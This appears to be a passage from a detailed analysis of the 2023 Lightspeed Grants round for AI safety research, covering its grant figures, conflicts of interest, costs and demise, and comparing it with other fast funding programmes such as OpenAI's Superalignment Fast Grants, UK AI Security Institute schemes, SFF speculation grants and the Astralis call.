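| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0 | $22,125 | $397,875 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
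| Wytham Abbey | $0 | $76,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $275,000 |

SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, is an example of this. Lightspeed and SFF together recommended $345,818 for it, but a speculator had already approved $885,000, so it kept the larger sum. Its entry in Lightspeed's column looks like the eighth-largest grant of the round, but it added no money.

Speculation grants to the four organisations had already covered $450,943 of what Lightspeed recommended, so the new money from Lightspeed was about $9.17 million, for 92 projects. Applying the rules to the whole table also reproduces the $2.51 million that SFF said had gone out beyond the two rounds' recommendations. That sum includes most of a $1 million grant Tallinn made directly to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

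The table of grants is easy to misread because SFF gave two footnote marks one meaning in the table and another in the totals for each funding source. In the totals, a double dagger marks Lightspeed money that speculation grants had already covered. In the table, it means tranche 1, so the $411,600 it marks in FAR AI's grant is the part that Lightspeed awarded in that tranche, not money from a speculator. In the totals, a single dagger marks the part of a speculation grant that exceeded the round's recommendation, while in the table it marks the whole speculation grant.

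### Grants to the organisers' own circle

Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the LTFF, where Habryka was a fund manager. He wrote in the 2024 fundraising post *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that he had spent 10% to 20% of his time on the LTFF over the previous five years.

The grant did not obviously enrich him, since the LTFF passes its money on to other people, but it did add to the funds he helped to distribute. There was also a sensible case for the grant, since the LTFF was short of money and could use it at once. SFF's evaluators, a separate group, recommended a much larger grant of $564,000 in their own round, which suggests that the LTFF would have looked like a good grantee even without a connection at Lightspeed.

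There is no public account of how Lightspeed handled the conflict. The launch post has no rule on conflicts of interest and does not name the evaluators. Habryka read and judged applications himself, but it is not public whether he controlled any of the money or who supported the LTFF's request. The LTFF, by comparison, had a written policy under which managers disclosed their conflicts and recused themselves from decisions involving the closest ones, such as a romantic relationship with an applicant within the past year.

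Conflicts of interest were bound to be common, because Lightspeed chose its evaluators partly for knowing the applicants or their references. Habryka reported in 2024 that about half of SFF's evaluators had historically been recused from Lightcone's own applications, because Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF recruits. If strict recusal had excluded the same share of Lightspeed's roughly five evaluators, two or three would have been able to fund a well-connected applicant.

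Lightcone did not apply for funding from the round. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka was not comfortable applying to a programme that Lightcone ran, because of the risk of corruption and bad incentives. Lightcone had never applied to the LTFF either, because of his role there. It did apply to SFF, which recommended $410,000 for it in the second half of 2023, including $250,000 already received as a speculation grant.

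This was a clear rule about the most obvious conflict of interest, and it cost Lightcone money. It did not cover applications from evaluators' friends and former colleagues, or from organisations where evaluators had other roles. In a field this small, those groups make up a large share of the applicants.

### What became of the organisations

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, has the best-documented record of any organisation Lightspeed backed. It was 18 months old in December 2024, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), so it began in about June 2023, the month Lightspeed opened.

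Apollo Research has grown a great deal since. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its legal form (Apollo Research, 2026). A separate team would build safety products, starting with monitoring for AI agents. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported much greater interest from the US government and plans for an office in Washington. Apollo Research says it also has an office in San Francisco and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. In November 2026, it described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining the training, testing and internal use of OpenAI's models.

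Lightspeed deserves only a little of the credit. It recommended $277,169 for Apollo, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2023 results show another $605,331 from the SFF round. Of this, $490,000 was a speculation grant that Apollo received before the round ended. The rest came through Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC), which SFF expected to handle most or all of Tallinn's grants to for-profit companies. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records another early grant. If quick money made a difference to Apollo in its first months, the speculation grant is more likely to be the reason than Lightspeed's grant, because it was earlier and larger.

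The figures below make the same comparison for other organisations. They count only money from funders in SFF's 2023 announcement, so Lightspeed's true share of each budget was smaller.

| Organisation | Lightspeed's new money | Other money in the announcement | Lightspeed's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palisade Research | $401,627 | $164,000 | 71% |
| FAR AI | $472,577 | $404,000 | 54% |
| Apollo Research | $277,169 | $605,331 | 31% |
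| LTFF | $197,659 | $564,000 | 26% |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | $426,000 | 6% |
| SERI MATS | $0 | $885,000 | 0% |

Palisade has the strongest claim to be a Lightspeed success. Most of the money listed for it in the announcement came from Lightspeed, and three years later Habryka cited it in *Lightcone Commons* as an example of the AI risk work that Tallinn has supported. That shows a continuing relationship with the same donor, which is weaker evidence of success than an independent assessment of Palisade's research.

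FAR AI was already running before 2023. Habryka's launch post lists an earlier grant of $524,000 to it, so Lightspeed helped it continue or expand. Timaeus, an interpretability group, got so little from Lightspeed that its later work provides almost no evidence about the round. The same is true of SERI MATS, because it would have had the same amount of money if Lightspeed had turned it down.

The LTFF recovered from its shortage, and in 2026 it contributed about $2 million to the opening round of Habryka's new platform. Lightspeed's $197,659 would have covered about six days of the fund's spending at its 2023 rate, so the recovery required much more money than Lightspeed provided.

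Even these percentages overstate Lightspeed's effect, because SFF took Lightspeed's grants into account when it set its own. If Lightspeed had refused Palisade, SFF might well have given Palisade more. In that case, the effect of Lightspeed's grant was to free some of SFF's money for other projects.

This objection doesn't apply to the 82 entries that got money only from Lightspeed. They account for $6.85 million, or 71% of the total, and many of them might have got nothing without the round. If Lightspeed made a big difference anywhere, it was probably here. But these are mostly individuals and small projects, and the least public information is available about them.

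### The announcement that never came

For 68 of the 95 grants, the table gives the receiving charity and the purpose only as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". These grants total $4.68 million, almost half of the money. The table lists the purpose of the other 27 as general support.

The promised announcement does not seem to have appeared. When someone publicly asked for a list of grants, Habryka agreed that Lightcone should have published its own table and said a retrospective might follow soon. There is no sign of the retrospective either, and *Lightcone Commons* mentions Lightspeed only as an earlier use of the software.

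Privacy was probably not the main obstacle to publishing a list of grants. Applicants knew from the launch post that Lightcone, the evaluators or the funders might publish evaluations, and the form had a separate field for confidential information. According to Bergal and colleagues, only 52 of the 327 grantees of the LTFF, which also funded many individuals, asked it to leave their grants out of its public report. A list with one sentence per grant would have taken little extra work, since Lightspeed's form already asked applicants for a one-sentence description.

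The table is also a list of recommendations, so it doesn't confirm that anyone received the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes its figures as amounts "meant to be granted". In the list for its next annual round, SFF warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or time-consuming to arrange, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes the same warning. Lightspeed's grants were at least as likely to run into such problems, because so many were to individuals, some of them abroad.

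It is unclear whether Tallinn paid the whole $9.62 million. The table lists all of it under his name, but the text above it describes him as the largest funder of the Lightspeed round, which implies there were others. Habryka had hoped Lightspeed would attract new donors, so how much the other funders gave would be one of the most useful figures Lightcone could still publish.

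## What the round cost and why it was not repeated

Lightcone paid each of Lightspeed's five evaluators $20,000 and spent about eight months of staff time on the round. Habryka gave these figures on the Effective Altruism Forum when a reader asked why Lightspeed had not come back. There is no retrospective, so Lightcone's account of the round is spread across forum comments like this one, a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen and a few paragraphs in fundraising posts. The 2024 post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, gives the wrong year for the round.

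### The cost of one round

Much of the staff time was Habryka's. He valued it at about $700,000 a year to Lightcone, although he drew no salary. He donates more to Lightcone than his salary would be, so taking one would only raise his taxes. The cost of the round therefore depends on how many of the eight months were his and how to value them. For other staff, a fair estimate is about $233,000 a year each, because Lightcone later budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff.

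| Price put on the eight months | Staff time | Total with evaluators' fees | Share of the $9.62M recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average staff cost throughout | $156,000 | $256,000 | 2.7% |
| Half Habryka's time, half average | $311,000 | $411,000 | 4.3% |
| Habryka's time throughout | $467,000 | $567,000 | 5.9% |

Lightcone spent between three and six cents for each dollar it recommended in grants. This excludes Tallinn's and the speculators' time, and what Habryka called "large diffuse effects on organizational attention". Fast Grants reported costs of under 3%, but that figure probably left out most of its founders' time too.

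On the middle estimate, each application cost nearly $700 to process and each of the 95 grants cost about $4,300 to make, more than four times the value of either of the two smallest grants. If the 600 applicants each spent the promised one or two hours on the form, they spent 600 to 1,200 hours in total. Lightcone's staff spent about 1,300 hours on the round. At the British research councils, applicants bore 89% of the cost of the competition. Lightspeed moved much of that cost from applicants to the organisers, who then had to find a funder to cover it.

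Habryka thought that running more rounds would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year. He didn't say how many rounds that would cover. It would equal 5.2% of the money granted if it covered one round of the same size each year, or 2.6% if it covered two.

Whether that is good value depends on what would have happened to the money otherwise. In the 2024 fundraising post, Habryka's best guess was that the S-Process had doubled the good done by the money SFF and others gave through it, and he was more confident of an improvement of at least 20% to 30%. He gave no evidence for either estimate, but even a 6% improvement would cover the highest cost in the table. However, most of Lightspeed's money was Tallinn's, and SFF could have distributed it with the same method. To justify its cost, Lightspeed therefore had to do better than another SFF round, by choosing better grants, paying sooner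 or attracting donors whom SFF could not.

### Open Philanthropy's exit grant

Habryka said Lightcone stopped mainly because it could not find anyone to pay for the work. He said that Open Philanthropy, one of Lightcone's largest funders, had refused to support anything except LessWrong.

Open Philanthropy's records list two grants to Lightcone, totalling $2.96 million over two years. One, of $2.59 million, was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects". The other, of $370,000, was an "exit grant", a final payment for the rest of Lightcone's work. The larger grant was therefore a little less restricted than Habryka's description suggests, though it is unclear whether Lightspeed would have counted as a new project. The exit grant would have paid for about nine months of Lightspeed at $500,000 a year, if Lightcone had needed it for nothing else.

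In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Habryka said Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy for help with Lightspeed's development and running costs, but not for money to give away. After six months of delays, while he was still expecting to explain his plans, Open Philanthropy told him it would fund only LessWrong, without having asked how much the other work would cost. His best guess was that staff had never seriously considered the request, or had dismissed it early.

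He thought the refusal did less damage than years of discouragement. He had gathered from conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them that they saw his work on SFF and Lightspeed as a waste of time. This is hard for an outsider to assess, because a grantee may hear a casual remark from a large funder as a warning, whether or not the speaker meant it as one.

The case for the refusal was reasonable, and Habryka accepted part of it. He said it was not crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn was better placed to pay for this work. Otherwise one large donor would have been covering another's administrative costs. Habryka replied that Lightspeed existed to bring in donors besides Tallinn, which would have helped the whole field. At $500,000 a year, it would have cost less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022. The disagreement was ultimately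 about whether new donors would have joined, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence.

Lightcone later lost its funding for LessWrong as well, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped accepting any Open Philanthropy recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributed this to worries about Moskovitz's reputation, and wrote that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

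Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, largely agreed about LessWrong. He said that Good Ventures had left the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue, and that he was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. He was also sceptical of some items on Lightcone's list of future projects. The list included more work on funding infrastructure, but Rose did not say which items he meant.

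### Moskovitz's reply

Moskovitz replied to Habryka in the 2024 discussion that they both wanted a wider range of donors and that having Good Ventures as the only large funder made that harder. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka from looking for other donors, but he did not confirm that it had.

Moskovitz agreed that the field had recently lost valuable time and energy, and accepted much of the responsibility. When FTX appeared, he had felt that the field was finally gaining more large donors. Another participant replied that two big funders had never been enough. Moskovitz said he had seen FTX as a sign of momentum, not as sufficient, and that he no longer felt more donors were coming.

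He expected Good Ventures' withdrawal to do some good, because Habryka and Open Philanthropy's staff would now spend more time looking for other money. But Lightcone could no longer afford some of its projects, including a platform for attracting new donors, and its staff had to spend their time raising money for Lightcone itself.

### The FTX suit

Lightcone also had a legal problem. According to a complaint that FTX's estate later filed, FTX and its foundation had sent Lightcone money between March and October 2022. An American bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments that a company made in the period before it failed, so that creditors get more of their money back. A charity may have to repay the money even if it has already spent it.

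In response to questions about the complaint, Habryka said on the forum that by the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts, mostly for renovation. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It therefore had no money of its own for at least part of the summer in which it was recommending millions of dollars in grants.

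The estate said Lightcone had ignored its attempts to contact it in 2023. Habryka admitted ignoring some of them. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as he recalled, they all advised him to wait because it was unclear whether the estate could settle such claims yet. He later thought this advice was a mistake, and that "my lawyer told me so" was generally a poor excuse for behaving badly. One questioner contrasted Lightcone with two other effective altruism charities, which had paid the estate as much as they had received in 2022. Habryka said he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had still had it. He had asked SFF and Open Philanthropy for money to repay creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

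The case was over by November 2024. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* puts the settlement at $1.7 million, about half of what Lightcone had received from FTX's Future Fund. Legal fees took another 15%, or roughly $500,000, which is as much as Habryka wanted for a year of Lightspeed. He wrote that the defence had taken up most of his energy for a year.

Tallinn and SFC, the parent organisation of SFF, supplied the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half totalled $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. The arrangement was still in force at the end of 2025, when SFF agreed to match donations to Lightcone at 25% but Lightcone received only 12.5%.

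Habryka said that distributing millions of dollars "didn't combine very well" with being sued. He did not explain why, but a donor would have good reason to hesitate before sending money through an organisation that might soon owe millions. The suit came in 2024, so it cannot explain any decision made in the autumn of 2023, although the threat already existed then. The suit is a good explanation for the lack of a second round in 2024.

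### Why nobody else paid

Few funders pay for work that mainly helps other funders. Habryka wrote in 2024 that Lightcone's donors, except for SFF, had always been less interested in its grantmaking tools than in its other projects. The work also closed off possible sources of income. For example, Lightcone had never applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, LTFF's sister fund, because Habryka was an LTFF manager.

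Lightspeed could have charged its donors a fee to cover its costs. A 5% fee on $9.62 million would have raised $481,000, almost exactly what Habryka said he needed for a year. Lightspeed's launch post mentions no such fee. Because Tallinn was the main donor, a fee would have amounted to asking him for another donation, and it might have put off the new donors Habryka hoped to attract. But those new donors would have shared the cost, and funders on *Lightcone Commons* now pay a fee of this size.

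Lack of money was probably only part of the reason the round was not repeated. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, and in 2024 its staff worked for about half their usual pay for more than six months, so $500,000 was a lot to find. Yet Lightcone kept other expensive commitments, above all Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that it had bought for $16.5 million and turned into an event venue. In 2025 its staff spent about eight months of working time rebuilding LessWrong's software, as much as the whole Lightspeed round had taken.

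These choices are easy to defend, because LessWrong was Lightcone's best-known project and clients' fees covered most of Lighthaven's costs, while Lightspeed earned nothing. But they show that Lightcone could still spend eight months on something it considered important enough. Late in 2025, Habryka again blamed a lack of funding for how little Lightcone had done that year to improve grantmaking.

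### Whether Lightspeed brought in other funders

Lightspeed appears to have done badly at its second aim, attracting donors besides Tallinn. Nobody has publicly named another donor to the round, although SFF's wording implies there was at least one. The $3.95 million Lightcone raised for the second tranche might have come partly from new donors, but it might equally have been more of Tallinn's money.

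Habryka's later remarks also suggest disappointment. In November 2024 he wrote that people who wanted to reduce the risks of AI still had no good way to give money and get real help choosing what to fund. Lightspeed was supposed to provide one, and he still believed it could grow into a system for distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The recruiting of funders started late. In the comments on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka wrote that he planned to approach more potential funders now that the round had opened. That left new funders about two months before the planned decisions, which is a short time to learn an unfamiliar method and trust it with a large sum.

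The round's publicity was also poorly suited to attracting funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Chen that he was very happy with Lightspeed, but that its message had been all about giving grantees a good experience. By 2026 he cared more about explaining the benefits to funders. A short form and a quick answer appeal to someone who needs a salary, but a donor learns little from them about whether the grants will be good.

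Chen thought a grantmaking platform could win donors over by starting small, so that they could watch one round and commit a little money to the next. Lightspeed never ran a second round, so its first is a poor test of whether the idea could have worked. Moskovitz joined the opening round of Habryka's new platform in 2026, which at least suggests that large donors did not object to the method.

### The odds of a second round

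Habryka wrote in the launch post that he expected to give away more money in future rounds. A commenter in the launch thread quoted the odds of another round from play-money traders on Manifold Markets as only 17% by February 2024 and 30% by the end of 2024. No other round had taken place by either date, but two related forecasts are too few to judge whether 30% was a sensible figure.

JJ Hepburn, who had criticised the name and the choice of the S-Process, wanted Lightspeed to return in some form. He thought its organisers could manage the main problems they had failed to foresee the first time. He seems right about several of the faults. Lightcone could have set up its payment system before making any venture grants, given the funders three weeks to decide instead of one, and checked for bounced emails. Some of the eight months presumably went into building things that a second round could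 reuse.

Habryka was interested in running Lightspeed again but unsure whether it was sustainable. He stopped mostly because of Lightcone's income and legal position, and fixing the faults Hepburn had noticed would not have changed either.

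## Other fast programmes for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Lightspeed did not return in 2024, but other funders kept offering AI safety researchers short application forms and quick decisions. Their budgets were similar to Lightspeed's or larger, from £4 million in Britain to about $10 million each from OpenAI and the Astralis Foundation. Few of these funders seem to have published how long applicants actually waited, so any comparison has to rely mostly on what they promised.

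### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened its $10 million programme five months after Lightspeed's deadline. Aschenbrenner (2023) announced it on 14 December in *Superalignment Fast Grants* and thanked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for supporting it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, although OpenAI ran the programme.

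"Superalignment" was OpenAI's term for the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI's launch post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, explained that companies train today's models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which may stop working once a model can write a million lines of code that nobody can reliably check. OpenAI wanted research on whether weak supervisors can train stronger systems, on what happens inside models, and on using AI to help people check other AI.

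University laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, whereas Fast Grants had relied on scientists' track records to decide quickly. A $10 million budget could fund at most 100 grants of the minimum size.

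OpenAI asked for little paperwork. It advised applicants to keep the main application short and attach anything longer. Grantees had to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. The company also hoped to pay computing money directly to students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it.

OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline, 18 February 2024, so everyone should have heard by 17 March. But the call was open for 66 days, so someone who applied on the first day could have waited 94 days under that promise. The long window gave academics time to plan a project over the winter holidays, but it was less useful to applicants who already had a plan and needed the money.

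In May 2024, two months after those replies were due, the leaders of the team behind the grants, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI within days of each other. The company disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people, according to Fortune (2024), which also reported that OpenAI had never kept a commitment to give the team computing power.

At least some grants continued after the team ended. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a July 2024 paper, thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant to one of its authors. In 2025 the University of Virginia's engineering school still described a project by the AI researcher Yu Meng as supported by a Superalignment grant. Meng works on training methods for AI systems that are both highly capable and safe.

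These two cases make it unlikely that OpenAI cancelled every grant in May, but they don't show whether it paid them all in full. They are also weak evidence of what the money achieved, because the governance paper had many authors with many funders, and an acknowledgement doesn't show whether the author would have done the work anyway.

The grantees were more at risk of losing contact with OpenAI than of losing their money. The company had planned to invite them to a shared chat group and hold office hours with its researchers, and much of that presumably depended on the team. OpenAI had also hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. By the time it could judge that year, the people who had designed the fellowship had left or were doing other work.

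A researcher choosing between funders might reasonably worry that a company can set up a grant programme quickly and drop it just as quickly, because either decision needs few people's agreement. Paying the whole grant at the start limits the harm, but someone who gives up a job for a one-year fellowship is also counting on a renewal.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute, to support outside alignment research. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administered the grant. OpenAI argued that no single organisation could ensure that advanced AI is safe. The gift was three-quarters the size of the 2023 programme, but the Alignment Project chooses its grantees much more slowly.

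### The British "fast grants"

The AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, announced its own fast grants at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They were for "systemic" safety, which concerns the hospitals, markets and other systems that people put AI into, as well as the models themselves. The institute's original notice was titled *Systemic AI safety fast grants*. The institute said applying "should be fast and easy", as quoted in Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*.

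Applicants had to wait about five months for the call to open, and by then the institute had dropped the word "fast" from the name. AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* gives the planned timetable:

| Date | Step | Days after deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 October 2024 | Call opens | – |
| 26 November 2024 | Applications close | 0 |
| By mid-December 2024 | Results of the first sift | about 19 |
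| Early January 2025 | Panel of experts meets | about 40 |
| By mid-January 2025 | Final decisions | about 50 |
| 5 February 2025 | Grants begin | 71 |

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the end of January for the decisions, which would add about two weeks to the planned turnaround. Even with the earlier date, the turnaround was five times the ten days that Britain's Medical Research Council had aimed for in its rolling COVID call, and longer than the month that Lightspeed had planned. At the time of the summit, the money was more than eight months away.

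Seventy-one days from deadline to start is still quick for a government research grant. The institute's applicants were universities, businesses and nonprofits, so most of the people involved presumably had salaries already and could usually wait. For people without salaries, the most useful part of the timetable was the sift in mid-December. If the institute told rejected applicants then, they waited less than three weeks, which is faster than most fast funders manage.

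The first phase of the AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants was worth £4 million, out of a planned £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. That was enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports more than 300 applications and 20 awards. Fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded. It is unclear whether the decisions and payments came on the planned dates.

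A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on threats such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. According to DSIT, the government department responsible for the institute, applications opened on 5 March 2025 and the institute would announce the successful projects within 12 weeks. If the 12 weeks ran from the opening, the announcement was due by 28 May.

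DSIT also said that the fund would prioritise work that would not happen without its support. This is a sensible aim, and the founders of Fast Grants asked their grantees afterwards whether their work had met it. But a reliable answer is even harder to get beforehand, because no applicant has a reason to admit that someone else would probably fund the work.

### A slower programme for scale

The Alignment Project, which did not advertise itself as fast, launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Further funding, including a gift from OpenAI, brought the total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the new money and the first awards together. Business Today (2026) dates OpenAI's contribution to 19 February 2026, so the first grantees heard roughly seven months after the launch.

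The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every submission, invited 101 applicants to write a full proposal, and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects to fund, which was around 7% of all applications and 59% of the full proposals invited.

The two-stage process spared about 700 teams from writing a full proposal, and the 101 that did write one had a better than even chance of being funded. Several respondents to the survey by Pollitt and colleagues had suggested a similar approach. Using two stages took longer, because the second could begin only after the first had finished and applicants had written their proposals.

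A fund would also find it hard to give applicants that much help and still decide quickly. An applicant who needs advice on a budget has to get the advice, revise the budget and send it back. A fund that promises an answer in two weeks can only judge the plan as submitted, which favours people who already know how to write one.

ACX Grants, a round run by the blogger Scott Alexander, had a similar acceptance rate in 2025, funding 42 of 654 applications (6.4%). It turned down the other 612 applicants, and the Alignment Project turned down more than 700. Fast funders tend to advertise how soon they can pay people, but at these acceptance rates an early refusal would help many more applicants.

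### A speculation grant as an entry ticket

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created speculation grants, which let one person commit money before a funding round, to help organisations that could not wait. They have since become the main way to enter the round. Under SFF's 2026 rules, only a speculation grant guarantees that evaluators will consider an application. Evaluators can also add applications themselves, but rarely do.

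More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had a speculation grant. An applicant's chance of getting a speculation grant could be far lower than that, because most of the applications that speculators turned down never reached the evaluators.

Applications for the main round closed on 22 April 2026, and speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count for it. SFF planned to announce the round's recommendations in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. Most organisations with a speculation grant receive it within a month of approval. A charity that applied on the last day might therefore have some money by early June and wait until December for the rest.

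Because of this requirement, applicants without a speculation grant on 6 May knew they were almost certainly out of that year's round. A speculator could still fund them later, which would guarantee them a place in the next round.

It also means that a speculator who thinks an application merely deserves a proper reading now has to fund it to get it read properly, even if the applicant is in no hurry. The fund tells speculators they don't need to change how they choose grants, but the many small grants in 2024 suggest that some already had.

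In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", each with its own expert evaluators. The speculators do not specialise, so a climate charity has to convince someone whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser chose, quite possibly for their knowledge of AI, before it reaches an evaluator who knows about climate. Speculators can move an application to the round where they think it has the best chance, which should help charities that applied to the wrong one.

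Individuals cannot use this route unless they have found a fiscal sponsor before applying, so SFF is a poor fit for independent researchers whose stipends are about to run out. Lightspeed arranged a sponsor for those who needed one, and OpenAI accepted applications from individuals.

SFF says the round that follows takes six to eight months in all. Someone at Manifund reported asking for up to $1.2 million one year and waiting about five months for a decision, which was a $90,000 grant. The wait had been two or three months in earlier years, and they thought changes to SFF's process explained the delay. Manifund had a high standard for speed, partly because its staff had watched Fast Grants.

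### The restriction on advocacy groups

In 2026 SFF stopped its speculators from making grants to advocacy groups. Habryka says this held up several million dollars.

Besides losing the early money, those groups may have lost their guaranteed place in the main round. If SFF applied its ordinary entry rule to them, they needed an evaluator to add them by hand, and any group added this way would still have waited until September for a decision. That is a serious delay for advocacy, where a grant's value can depend on its arriving before a single vote or hearing.

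SFF's reasons are less clear, because its published answers to applicants and speculators about the 2026 round do not mention the restriction. In those answers, SFF does say that Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, who are supposed to consider SFF's mission and Tallinn's priorities as well as use their own judgement. Since Tallinn lets about 40 people commit his money without a meeting, he can reasonably keep decisions about some kinds of grant for himself.

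A donor might have good reasons to single out advocacy in this way. American law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so advocacy grants may need closer legal checks. A political campaign is also more likely than a mathematics project to embarrass its funder, and the harm is hard to undo once the money has been paid. Even a $20,000 grant can tie a donor's name to a campaign. These are only possible explanations, and SFF may have had others.

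SFF does not seem to object to advocacy in general, since its 2026 announcements invited applications for policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy on animal welfare. More likely, it had a concern specific to AI policy or wanted evaluators to review advocacy before any money went out.

Habryka's figure is also hard to interpret without a list of the groups. "Held up" could mean that the groups received the same money some months later, or that they never received it. Habryka had an interest in the matter, since he was one of the speculators and was building a rival platform, but being a speculator also made him well placed to know which grants he and his colleagues could not make.

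### The Astralis call on middle powers

In 2026, the Astralis Foundation and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, opened a call for work on "middle powers", countries such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada that do not lead AI development but can still influence it. Some make essential parts for AI chips, and others could host talks between the United States and China or help verify an agreement. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

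Astralis offered the same budget and grant sizes as OpenAI had three years earlier, but described its timetable differently. It assessed applications as they arrived, up to a deadline of 23 October. It expected to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight, "perhaps much sooner". The first form was meant to take less than an hour for applicants who already had a project in mind.

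Astralis's two-part promise is more useful than a single decision date. After four weeks, applicants should know whether the foundation is interested, and can start looking elsewhere if it isn't. Astralis can then spend the second month checking references and budgets for the remaining applications. Lightspeed's main round had no intermediate step, so all applicants waited for the same announcement.

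It is too early to judge whether Astralis has met its promised deadlines, because someone who applied on the last day should have had a reply by 20 November 2026 but is not due a final decision until 18 December. Decisions on applications from the first weeks of the call would be the easiest to check, if the foundation publishes them with dates.

The foundation gave a reason for hurrying similar to that of COVID funders. It thinks AI systems that can automate AI research will probably exist within a decade and may come much sooner, and that middle powers are running out of time to influence the outcome. Researchers who expect slower progress would see less need to rush.

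### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Money | Grant size | Planned time to decision | Actual time | Applications and grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightspeed Grants, main round (2023) | $5M, later $9.62M | median $54,900 | 31 days after deadline | 33 days for refusals, perhaps 45 for grants | about 600; 95 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (2023–24) | $10M | $100,000–$2M | 28 days after deadline | no figure | no figure |
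| UK Systemic Safety Grants (2024–25) | £4M in first phase | up to £200,000 | about 50 days after deadline | no figure | over 300; 20 |
| UK Challenge Fund (2025) | no figure | up to £200,000 | within 12 weeks, apparently of opening | no figure | no figure |
| UK Alignment Project (2025–26) | £27M in total | no figure | no figure | about 7 months after launch | over 800; 60 |
| SFF speculation grants (2026) | about $20M in early 2025 | no fixed size | usually a few weeks to a month | no figure | no figure |
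| SFF main round (2026) | $14M–$28M | no fixed size | 4 to 5 months after deadline | no figure | no figure |
| Astralis call (2026) | about $10M | mostly $100,000–$2M | within 8 weeks | too early | no figure |
| ACX Grants (2025) | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | 654; 42 |

The planned times start from different points. A calculation makes three of them easier to compare. Suppose applications to each programme arrived evenly while its call was open. The average applicant would then have waited half the length of the call, plus the time from the deadline to the decision:

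| Programme | Call open for | Deadline to decision | Average planned wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightspeed, main round | 29 days | 31 days | about 46 days |
| OpenAI | 66 days | 28 days | 61 days |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | 42 days | about 50 days | about 71 days |

On this measure, Lightspeed planned to be quicker than OpenAI, although OpenAI promised a shorter turnaround after its deadline. Many people apply at the last moment, so the real averages were probably closer to the middle column. An applicant who finishes early can use some of the wait to improve the application before submitting it, but cannot get a decision any sooner.

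None of the three would have been much faster than the LTFF's median of 29 days, and two would have been clearly slower. The newer programmes mainly offered a set date, though for most of them there is no public record of whether the funder met it.

### What rounds do to easy and hard applications

All of these funders except SFF's speculators set a deadline, and most decided on the applications together. A grantmaker argued against such rounds in the forum discussion where JJ Hepburn criticised Lightspeed's use of the S-Process. The grantmaker said that some of the most valuable grants need an answer very quickly, and that evaluation times vary enormously. In a round, therefore, applicants with easy cases wait much longer than they need to, and evaluators have to turn down hard cases that might have been good.

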